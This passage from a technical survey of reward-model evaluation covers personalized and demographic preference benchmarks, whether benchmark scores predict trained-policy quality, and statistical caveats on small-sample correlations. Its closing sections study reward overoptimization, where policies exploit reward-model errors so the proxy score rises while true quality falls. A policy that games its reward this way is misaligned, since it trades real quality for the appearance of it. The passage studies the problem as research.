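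For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, this training reduced the typical error in the predicted share from about 34 percentage points to 28. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced it to 29, so the training added little on this measure, though it raised agreement with the majority from 81% to 87%. The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment doesn't show that the method captures the views of real minorities. A predicted 70–30 split also doesn't identify which users are in the 30%.

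### Testing whether groups read a question alike

Detecting whether groups of annotators interpret the same statements differently requires a formal test of measurement invariance. Sang and Stanton (2021) ran one in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*. They had 170 people rate two social media posts, one hateful and one neutral, on statements such as "This post encourages violence." They reduced the statements to 13 that measured five aspects of hate speech, then compared annotators above and below the age of 33.

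The researchers first fitted a model with the same structure in both age groups but separate parameter values for each. They then constrained the groups to share more of those values, one level of invariance at a time, and checked whether the model fitted significantly worse.

| What the age groups had to share | p-value for worse fit |
|---|---|
| Loadings | 0.36 |
| Loadings and intercepts | 0.82 |
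| Loadings, intercepts and amount of noise | 0.00003 |

Only the strictest level of the test failed. The older and younger annotators seem to have used the statements in the same way, with different amounts of noise, so it's reasonable to compare their average ratings. The test doesn't support Sang and Stanton's stronger conclusion that older and younger people hold different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. It could also have missed real differences, because only 27 of the 170 people were in the older group.

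*Who and What?* comes closer to testing individual items. It found no clear overall gaps between demographic groups in POPQUORN, but some traits changed how people reacted to particular wording. Hateful words, for example, raised the offensiveness ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. Older people may understand "offensive" differently, or they may object more strongly to the words.

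Ghafouri and colleagues didn't run an invariance test on preference data. Such a test would need more than a single overall choice for each pair of answers. Annotators could also record which answer is more informative, which is more supportive and which is easier to act on. Researchers could then check whether those judgments relate to "helpful" in the same way in every group.

### Whose opinions the scores match

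Groups can also be compared by how closely a reward model's scores match their opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and had seven open reward models from 2023 score every option. The scores for each question were then converted into shares:

$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{option})}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(c)}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two answers to several. Elle compared the shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. When the options have an order, such as "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", the distance between two sets of shares depends on how much opinion would have to move, and by how many steps, to make them match. Alignment is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance, so 1 is a perfect match.

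Suppose 30% of a group agrees, 40% is unsure and 30% disagrees. The table shows how three imaginary reward models would compare.

| Scores for the three options | Implied shares | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.71 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.57 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.97 |

The first two models rank the options identically, but the one with larger gaps between its scores matches the group less well. The model that matches best gives every option the same score. High alignment can therefore mean that a reward model barely distinguishes between the options.

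This may be why alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On questions from PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.93 for one reward model to 0.73 for another. Elle puts more weight on the order of the groups, which was fairly stable. The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

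The rank correlation between pairs of reward models' orderings of the groups averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education and 0.05 for US citizenship. If the citizenship category has two groups, the average would be 0.05 if five reward models put one group first and two put the other first.

A stable order may partly reflect how divided each group is, rather than how well the reward models' scores represent its opinions. A group whose answers are spread evenly across the options will match any reward model with small score gaps. Survey options are also much shorter than the replies that reward models normally score.

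Elle also added a description of the target group to the prompt. The effects were tiny, and most reward models matched the groups better without it. UltraRM, one of the seven, had improved greatly in tests by Pitis and colleagues when a sentence stated what mattered to the user. A demographic label is less useful because the model still has to infer what the person wants.

### Groups that speak different languages

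M-RewardBench (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and found that reward models did worse outside English. Better translations raised the scores, so some of the gap came from the translated items, as Dhar and colleagues' results on translated questions would suggest.

A benchmark translated from English into Turkish keeps the original answer key, so it tests whether a reward model ranks replies the same way in both languages. That is a sensible requirement for a maths problem, but Turkish speakers may prefer a different reply to a request for family advice. Finding out would require new votes from them.

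### Judging for one person

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, uses individual users instead of groups. It has 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's personal needs, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those that covered the points and about 1.5 to those that avoided them.

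The makers conclude that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but in their own ratings the better answers also scored higher for general helpfulness. The better answers averaged 4.9 or more in nearly every case, while the worse ones averaged between 4.3 and 4.6. After training on similar pairs, a classifier that used only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" picked out the better answers 61 to 65% of the time. A reward model can therefore beat chance without knowing anything about the user.

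In the main test, the reward models don't receive the user's history, so they have to infer what the user needs. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy, from 72.4% to 75.9% across the three subjects, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 66.6% and 71.9%. When Gemini-3-Flash was given the list of points, it scored 98 to 99%, so the pairs are clear once the judge is given what the user wants. The main-test accuracies therefore mostly measure how well a reward model infers the needs of an unknown user.

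Supplying the raw history made the reward models less accurate. *Using Context Is Not Enough*, from September 2026, offers a likely reason. It tested reward models trained to use a user's recorded choices. When the test reversed those choices, the models kept the same verdict in 86% of the cases they had judged correctly. The recorded choices had still greatly improved accuracy in training, so the models were probably using the topics of past questions more than the user's choices.

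Personalized RewardBench also claims to predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. The paper tests this by using six scalar reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train policies with PPO. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model with half a billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, graded the resulting answers against each user's list of points. The table averages the results over the three subjects.

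| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and results is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate reward model came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, so the conclusion depends heavily on one model.

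The benchmark's makers compare these correlations with those of two earlier personalised test sets, which were between 0.03 and 0.14. They didn't compare them with general benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, so the results don't show that a personalised benchmark predicts better than a general one. The comparison also favoured the new benchmark, because the model judge used the same lists of points that had shaped that benchmark's answer pairs.

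The PPO scores are hard to interpret for another reason. The untrained policy averaged 0.136, and training with two of the six reward models produced policies that scored lower. The training omitted the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, so the ranking may partly reflect which runs went wrong. The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs, but those pairs sharply contrast a suitable answer with an unsuitable one. The judge may be less reliable when grading the weak answers of a half-billion-parameter policy.

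## How well benchmark rank predicts the quality of the trained model

The most direct way to check what a benchmark predicts is to train a policy with each of several reward models. Each reward model requires a full training run and a round of grading, so most studies test few of them. *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, trained policies with only six.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues ran the first test of this kind against human votes. They picked nine popular, recent reward models that ranked high on RewardBench and used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model.

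The starting model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 1,000 from tests of general knowledge and maths. Each reward model then scored all the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The random draws were the same for every reward model. DPO then trained a separate policy on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.

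For six days, Chatbot Arena visitors compared the nine policies with each other, with the starting model and with two other Llama models, without knowing which was which. A Bradley-Terry model turned their 12,190 votes into Arena Scores. On this scale, a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes.

| Reward model | Human votes matched (%) | Correctness pairs right (%) | Policy's Arena Score | 95% interval |
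|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
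| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The choice of reward model clearly mattered. The best policy came close to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size, which scored 1228. Four policies scored slightly below the starting model, but the intervals overlap, so training with those four reward models may have made no difference to voters' preferences. A reward model's size was a poor guide to how well its policy scored. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the policy trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

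Frick and colleagues report that the Arena Scores correlate at 0.77 with PPE and negatively with RewardBench. In the published results, the correlation varies by PPE score. It is 0.71 for accuracy on all the human votes, 0.79 for votes about coding prompts, and about 0.60 for average accuracy on the correctness pairs.

PPE's human-vote section had an advantage in predicting votes on the trained models, because its response pairs, most of the training prompts and those final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. If Arena visitors like a certain style, a reward model that scores that style highly will do well on the benchmark and train a policy that they like. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena Scores for style, the correlations for the human-vote section fell slightly, while those for the correctness section stayed the same.

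RewardBench, however, was at a disadvantage because the team had picked reward models that already scored highly on it, which left only small differences to detect. The negative correlation is therefore a reason not to choose between the leading models by their RewardBench scores, but it doesn't show that RewardBench would fail to separate good reward models from bad ones.

How a benchmark is scored also affects how well it predicts the trained model's quality. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered the 20 language models in the PPE votes almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, the highest of the nine reward models. But it matched only 56.6% of individual votes, fewer than the 59.8% matched by always picking the longer answer, and the policy trained with it did no better than the starting model. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary on Chatbot Arena's website, Frick,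 Li and colleagues suggest choosing a reward model by accuracy if it will be used for training, where it ranks individual answers, and by rank correlation if it will be used to compare whole language models. Accuracy isn't a reliable guide either. OffsetBias also matched fewer votes than the length rule, but the policy trained with it was the fourth best.

### How precise is a correlation from nine cases?

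A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models is compatible with almost any positive relationship. The usual way to find a 95% interval is to convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The correlation of 0.77 between benchmark scores and policy quality comes from nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.22 to 0.95 (Fisher's z = 1.02, standard error = 1/√6 = 0.41). Benchmark scores could therefore explain anywhere from about 5% to about 90% of the variation in policy quality. Narrowing the interval would take more reward models. More votes would hardly help, because voting noise accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between the nine Arena Scores.

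The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracy on human votes and were used to train the two best policies. Without them, the correlation between that accuracy and the Arena Scores drops from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of PPE's authors also helped to build Athene. Their involvement can't have swayed the voters, because the voting was blind, but the finding needs to be repeated with other reward models because it rests on two related ones.

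Another reason for caution is the number of metrics the team compared. They tried five metrics on each of five correctness tests and seven metrics on each of seven categories of human votes, 74 correlations in all. A metric with no real relationship to policy quality still has about a 0.8% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.77 with nine cases. With 74 independent metrics of this kind, the chance that at least one reaches 0.77 is 43%. These 74 overlap a great deal, so the real chance is lower. It would be about 7% if they contained only as much independent information as ten metrics. Accuracy was also the obvious metric to try, so its result should be discounted less than an obscure metric's would be.

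All 74 correlations use the same nine policies, so agreement between the metrics isn't independent evidence. If the training run with the InternLM2-20B reward model happened to go badly, every metric that rates that model highly would look worse at once.

The same caution applies to the finding about weak domains. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six categories of prompt, such as maths and coding, on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by a score near the bottom of its range instead of its average. For accuracy, the correlation with the Arena Scores peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. That's plausible, but with nine cases the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is far too small to support it, and they also tried many cut-off points, which adds still more comparisons.

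### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues had far more cases for their first test of RewardBench 2 because best-of-N sampling needs no training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model at an early stage of post-training, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt, and the selected answers were graded. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average scores of their selected answers on the seven tests.

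With 113 cases, the 95% interval is narrow, from 0.82 to 0.91. It should be somewhat wider, because the team trained many of the reward models from the same few starting models and datasets. The Factuality domain predicted the results best, and Math was especially informative about maths and coding. Focus and Ties predicted less, but this doesn't show that they are poor measures, because the seven tests hardly cover what those domains measure.

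A strong correlation is unsurprising here because the two tasks are similar. On RewardBench 2 a reward model picks the best of four answers, and in this test it picks the best of 16, mostly on questions with a checkable result. The test is good evidence that the benchmark's scores carry over to new prompts and answers, but it doesn't train a model that could learn from the reward model's mistakes.

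The result also depends on using a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger ones (the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct), which got so many of their 16 answers right that a poor reward model would often pick a correct one anyway. The results on the different tests then stopped correlating even with each other, so the team went back to the weaker policy. That was a sensible way to tell reward models apart, but for a developer with a strong policy, the choice of reward model will probably matter less on tests like these.

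### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, on prompts from the Tulu preference data. They scored each policy by its average on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 before PPO, and the Tulu 3 version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

In the table, *matched* reward models are those the team calls on-policy. They are built on a version of Tulu 3 8B and trained on data that includes the Tulu collection.

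| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, competent | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

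Among matched reward models, RewardBench 2 scores distinguish bad models from competent ones, but above about 50 they don't predict policy quality. The worst reward model scored 6.1 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 38.0. The nine competent models span almost 19 points on the benchmark, yet their policies scored within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

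The correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.88 across the 12 matched models and −0.26 across the nine competent ones. Leaving out the lowest-scoring of the nine changes the second figure only to −0.22. The 95% interval around −0.26 runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so the negative sign is weak evidence of a negative relationship.

Even the small differences between the nine policies may be mostly chance. Two of the reward models were trained almost identically, with the same starting model, preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a difference of 0.8 points, while the full range across all nine policies is 1.2 points.

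### Restricted range or a real plateau?

We should expect some drop in the correlation, because the nine competent models are more alike than all 12. Statisticians call this *restricted range*, and a standard formula predicts the size of the drop. If r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group, the expected correlation is

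$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The standard deviation of RewardBench 2 scores is 19.2 across all 12 matched models and 5.9 across the nine competent ones, so their ratio, u, is 0.31. With r = 0.88, the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of about 0.5 for the nine, so restricted range could explain a fall of that size. A further fall to −0.26 would also require an unlucky sample, since 0.5 is just outside the confidence interval around −0.26.

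The formula assumes that policy quality rises linearly with benchmark score, but it doesn't appear to in these data. The best-fit line for the 12 matched models rises by about 0.3 points for each point on RewardBench 2. It predicts a gain of 5.5 points from the lowest to the highest of the nine competent models, but the policies trained with those models show no upward trend. The plateau therefore seems real, at least in this setup, and Malik and colleagues note that earlier PPO experiments also found one.

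The plateau could come from the training method instead of the reward models. All nine policies scored close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data, and that may be about the highest score possible with this policy and these prompts. If so, a longer run or a stronger policy might reveal differences that this test couldn't.

Malik and colleagues graded each reward model by the best checkpoint from its runs across several training settings, which may also have hidden some differences. A careful developer with good tests would choose a checkpoint the same way. However, a reward model whose policy improves and then collapses can get the same grade as one whose policy stays good. That difference matters a lot to developers who can't monitor true quality during training.

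### When the reward model doesn't match the policy

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. But when used in PPO, they raised the policy's average score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine matched models. The top scorer on the benchmark produced the smallest gain of any competent reward model, 0.4 points. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for straying from the starting policy.

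The reward models' settings allow two fairly clean comparisons. One Llama-based reward model used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes as the two nearly identical Tulu-based ones, so only the starting model differed. Its policy scored 56.4, while theirs scored 59.5 and 60.3. A third Tulu-based model used the same settings but learned from the Skywork data alone, and its policy scored 58.5. Starting from Llama instead of Tulu therefore lowered the policy's score by 3 to 4 points, and training on the Skywork data alone lowered it by 1 to 2.

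The models in this comparison, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both start from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a partial explanation. A reward model is most reliable on text like the answers it was trained on, and its scores become less trustworthy as training moves the policy away from them. The Tulu preference data include answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that PPO then trained, so a reward model trained only on the Skywork data starts by scoring less familiar text. But this can't explain everything, because the Llama-based reward model trained on the Tulu data had the same training answers as its Tulu-based counterparts, and its policy still did worse than either policy trained with a Skywork-only reward model.

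Four other benchmarks failed in the same way. The table shows the correlation between each benchmark's scores for these reward models and the results, excluding the three models trained on flipped preferences.

| Benchmark | Best of 16, 14 models | PPO, 14 models | PPO, nine matched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
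| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.44 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 | 0.12 |

Every benchmark predicts the best-of-16 results to some degree, and none predicts the PPO results. The large negative correlations come from the five mismatched reward models, which score well on most of the benchmarks and produce the five weakest policies. These correlations don't mean that better judgment harms a policy. Among the nine matched models, all five correlations are compatible with zero.

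Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should use a top reward model's data and settings to train their own, starting from a model in their policy's lineage. The top model itself may work well for best-of-N sampling but badly for PPO. This is good advice for similar setups, but the evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models, one alternative starting model and one policy. Reward models from a different lineage can also work. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B clearly improved a Llama policy, although that experiment used DPO, where the policy learns from a fixed set of its own earlier answers.

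### Why other studies report stronger or weaker prediction

*Probing Preference Representations* reports much better prediction for its benchmark, MRMBench. The benchmark uses a simple classifier to test whether a reward model's internal representations capture six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness. The team built ten reward models and used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO. They calculated how often each trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's on each quality, using XSTest prompts for harmlessness and AlpacaEval 2 for the rest. The correlation between MRMBench accuracy and this win rate was above 0.8 for every quality.

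The ten reward models make this an easy test. They were trained from two starting models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on five amounts of preference data, between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs. More data and a larger starting model should improve almost any measure of a reward model, so an ordinary accuracy benchmark might have correlated just as well with the win rates. The experiment shows that MRMBench can distinguish well-trained reward models from undertrained ones, but developers usually face a harder choice between finished models that differ in their data, design and origin.

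These reward models were mismatched with their policy in much the same way as Malik and colleagues' Llama-based ones. They started from Llama instruct models, while the policy was a separately fine-tuned version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Yet in a later experiment with the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the most data, ordinary PPO produced a policy with a 57% win rate on AlpacaEval. So this kind of mismatch doesn't always prevent improvement, but without a matched reward model for comparison, we can't tell how much it reduced the improvement.

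The largest recent test, by contrast, found that a reward model's accuracy predicted the trained policy's improvement weakly at best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained four small policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. It paired each policy with 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and ran each pairing three times, for 156 runs in all. The training algorithm was RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. Rank correlations between reward-model accuracy and policy improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. This held even when accuracy was measured on the training prompts, and even for adjusted versions of accuracy that count only the more harmful errors. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement markedly less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

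This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the others, since it repeats its runs and covers several policies and a wide range of reward models. Its main weakness is that it measured the "true" quality of an answer by the score another reward model, ArmoRM, gave it. ArmoRM matches 60.6% of PPE's human votes, barely more than always picking the longer answer would. A reward model could therefore train a policy that people like but ArmoRM scores poorly. But the team found similar trends when a different reward model or a GPT model judged the answers, so the choice of ArmoRM probably doesn't explain the weak correlations.

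The choice of outcome measure can change which reward model looks better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used PPO to train one policy with the InternLM2-7B reward model and another with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The policies averaged 57.8 and 57.9 on 20 tests, though the InternLM2 policy scored 4 points higher on coding and the Skywork policy over 3 points higher on maths. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, voters clearly preferred the policy trained with InternLM2-7B to the one trained with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. The two studies also used different training methods, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a benchmark that predicted the votes perfectly would have scored the two reward models far apart, even though their policies' averages on the 20 tests differed by only 0.1 points.

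The table compares the main results. Lai and colleagues found that sound rationales predicted policy quality better than accuracy did, and the table includes their accuracy figures. The intervals for rank correlations are approximate.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Outcome measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven tests | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
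| Malik and colleagues | 9 matched | PPO, 8B policy | Nine tests | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO, 8B policy | Human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| *Probing Preference Representations* | 10 | PPO, 8B policy | Win rates | Above 0.8 | 0.34 to 0.95 (at 0.8) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO, 8B policy | Tests, including chat | 0.22 to 0.38 | −0.52 to 0.88 (at 0.38) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | PPO, 0.5B policy | Model judge with each user's criteria | 0.37 (rank) | −0.63 to 0.91 |
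| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 per policy | RLOO, 1B–3B policies | Another reward model | Below 0.4 (rank) | −0.19 to 0.78 (at 0.4) |

The results for trained policies hardly conflict, because their intervals are so wide. A true correlation of about 0.4 would fit all of them, provided that the MRMBench figures aren't far above 0.8. That isn't enough to make 0.4 a good estimate, because the studies used different benchmarks and different ranges of reward models and may not share a single correlation. With intervals this wide, correlations of 0.77 for PPE in one study and −0.26 for RewardBench 2 in another don't show that PPE is the better benchmark. In the one experiment that scored the same reward models on both, neither benchmark predicted the PPO results.

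Settling the question would take many more training runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 47 reward models, each used to train a policy. The reward models should all be good enough that a developer might choose them. The study would also need repeated runs to measure the noise, and policies from several families to separate the effect of lineage from the effect of judgment. The policies behind the correlations in the table are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the trouble Malik and colleagues had with stronger policies in best-of-16 sampling suggests that results from small, weak policies may not carry over to large ones.

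## Why accuracy and trained-model quality come apart

Suppose a policy writes five answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. From highest to lowest, reward model A ranks them 5, 2, 1, 4, 3, and reward model B ranks them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. Each model orders six of the ten possible pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 60%. But a developer who keeps the top-ranked answer gets the best answer with A and the worst with B.

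The difference depends on how strongly the developer selects. The table shows the average quality of the chosen answer when the developer draws N of the five answers at random and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest.

| N | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The models are almost equally useful when choosing between two answers. All four of B's mistakes come from ranking the worst answer first, so B picks that answer whenever it is sampled, which happens more often as N grows. A also makes four mistakes, but none involve the best answer, so A picks the best answer whenever it is sampled. Accuracy misses this difference because it counts every pair equally, while the answer chosen when N is large depends on the top of the ranking.

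### Overoptimization

With model B, stronger selection makes the results worse. Researchers call it overoptimization when pushing the reward model's score higher makes true quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimized a policy against each small model using best-of-N sampling or PPO. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which they treated as the measure of true quality, rose and then fell.

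They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its answers become less typical of the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

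Here α determines the early gains and β determines the later losses. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain from best-of-N sampling would peak at d = 2, or about 147 answers, and be 5% below that peak at 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true reward. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the true reward at any given distance and worked much like stopping optimization early, though the team warns that this result may depend on its settings.

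DPO has the same problem, even though it skips the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

How far a developer can usefully optimize against a reward model depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified setting that the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Raising K far beyond log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. They tested the formula by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and training smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.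 For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain. Under either curve, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. In these tests, they selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy.

### Random errors and worse ones

The simplest account of overoptimization is that a reward model's score equals true quality plus random noise. High scores then partly reflect lucky noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this account to link accuracy to overoptimization. If quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_q and σ_z, their equations amount to

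$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_z}, \qquad \text{real share of a score gain} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of any rise in the score would be real, compared with half at 75% and about nine-tenths at 90%. If all errors were like this, accuracy would be an excellent guide, and true quality would never fall as the score rose. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the fall they observed needs another explanation.

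One possible explanation is that very large scoring errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that when errors follow a bell curve, drawing more answers never lowers the expected quality of the chosen one. When extreme errors are frequent enough, the top score among very many answers mostly reflects an extreme error, and the chosen answer is no better than a random one.

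The reward model's errors may also be larger for bad answers than for good ones. In simulations with such errors, best-of-N sampling sometimes did worse than choosing an answer at random. In one simulated case, drawing more answers lowered quality even though the reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen and colleagues also tested how well accuracy predicts the damage that a flawed reward model does. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as flawed substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each model.

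*Policy regret* is how far a policy falls short of one optimized directly for the truth. Wen and colleagues estimated it from a ratio:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized for the flawed reward model, and π* is the policy optimized for the true reward. If J is 1 for π₀, 4 for π and 5 for π*, the ratio is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so optimizing for the flawed reward model misses a quarter of the possible gain.

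The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of that size. But reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different regret, even though the test was easy. The ten models differed only in how many random label errors they had learned from, whereas real reward models also differ in their data, starting models and biases.

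The most informative test pairs for PPO combined a highly ranked answer with a middling one, while those for best-of-N sampling combined a middling answer with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to order good answers correctly. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, went further and compared 16 benchmark designs. They used maths problems, where a correct result can stand for true quality, and 14 existing reward models. For each one they fitted a curve f to the true reward and a curve g to the reward model's score as best-of-N selection grew stronger. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the true one:

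$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

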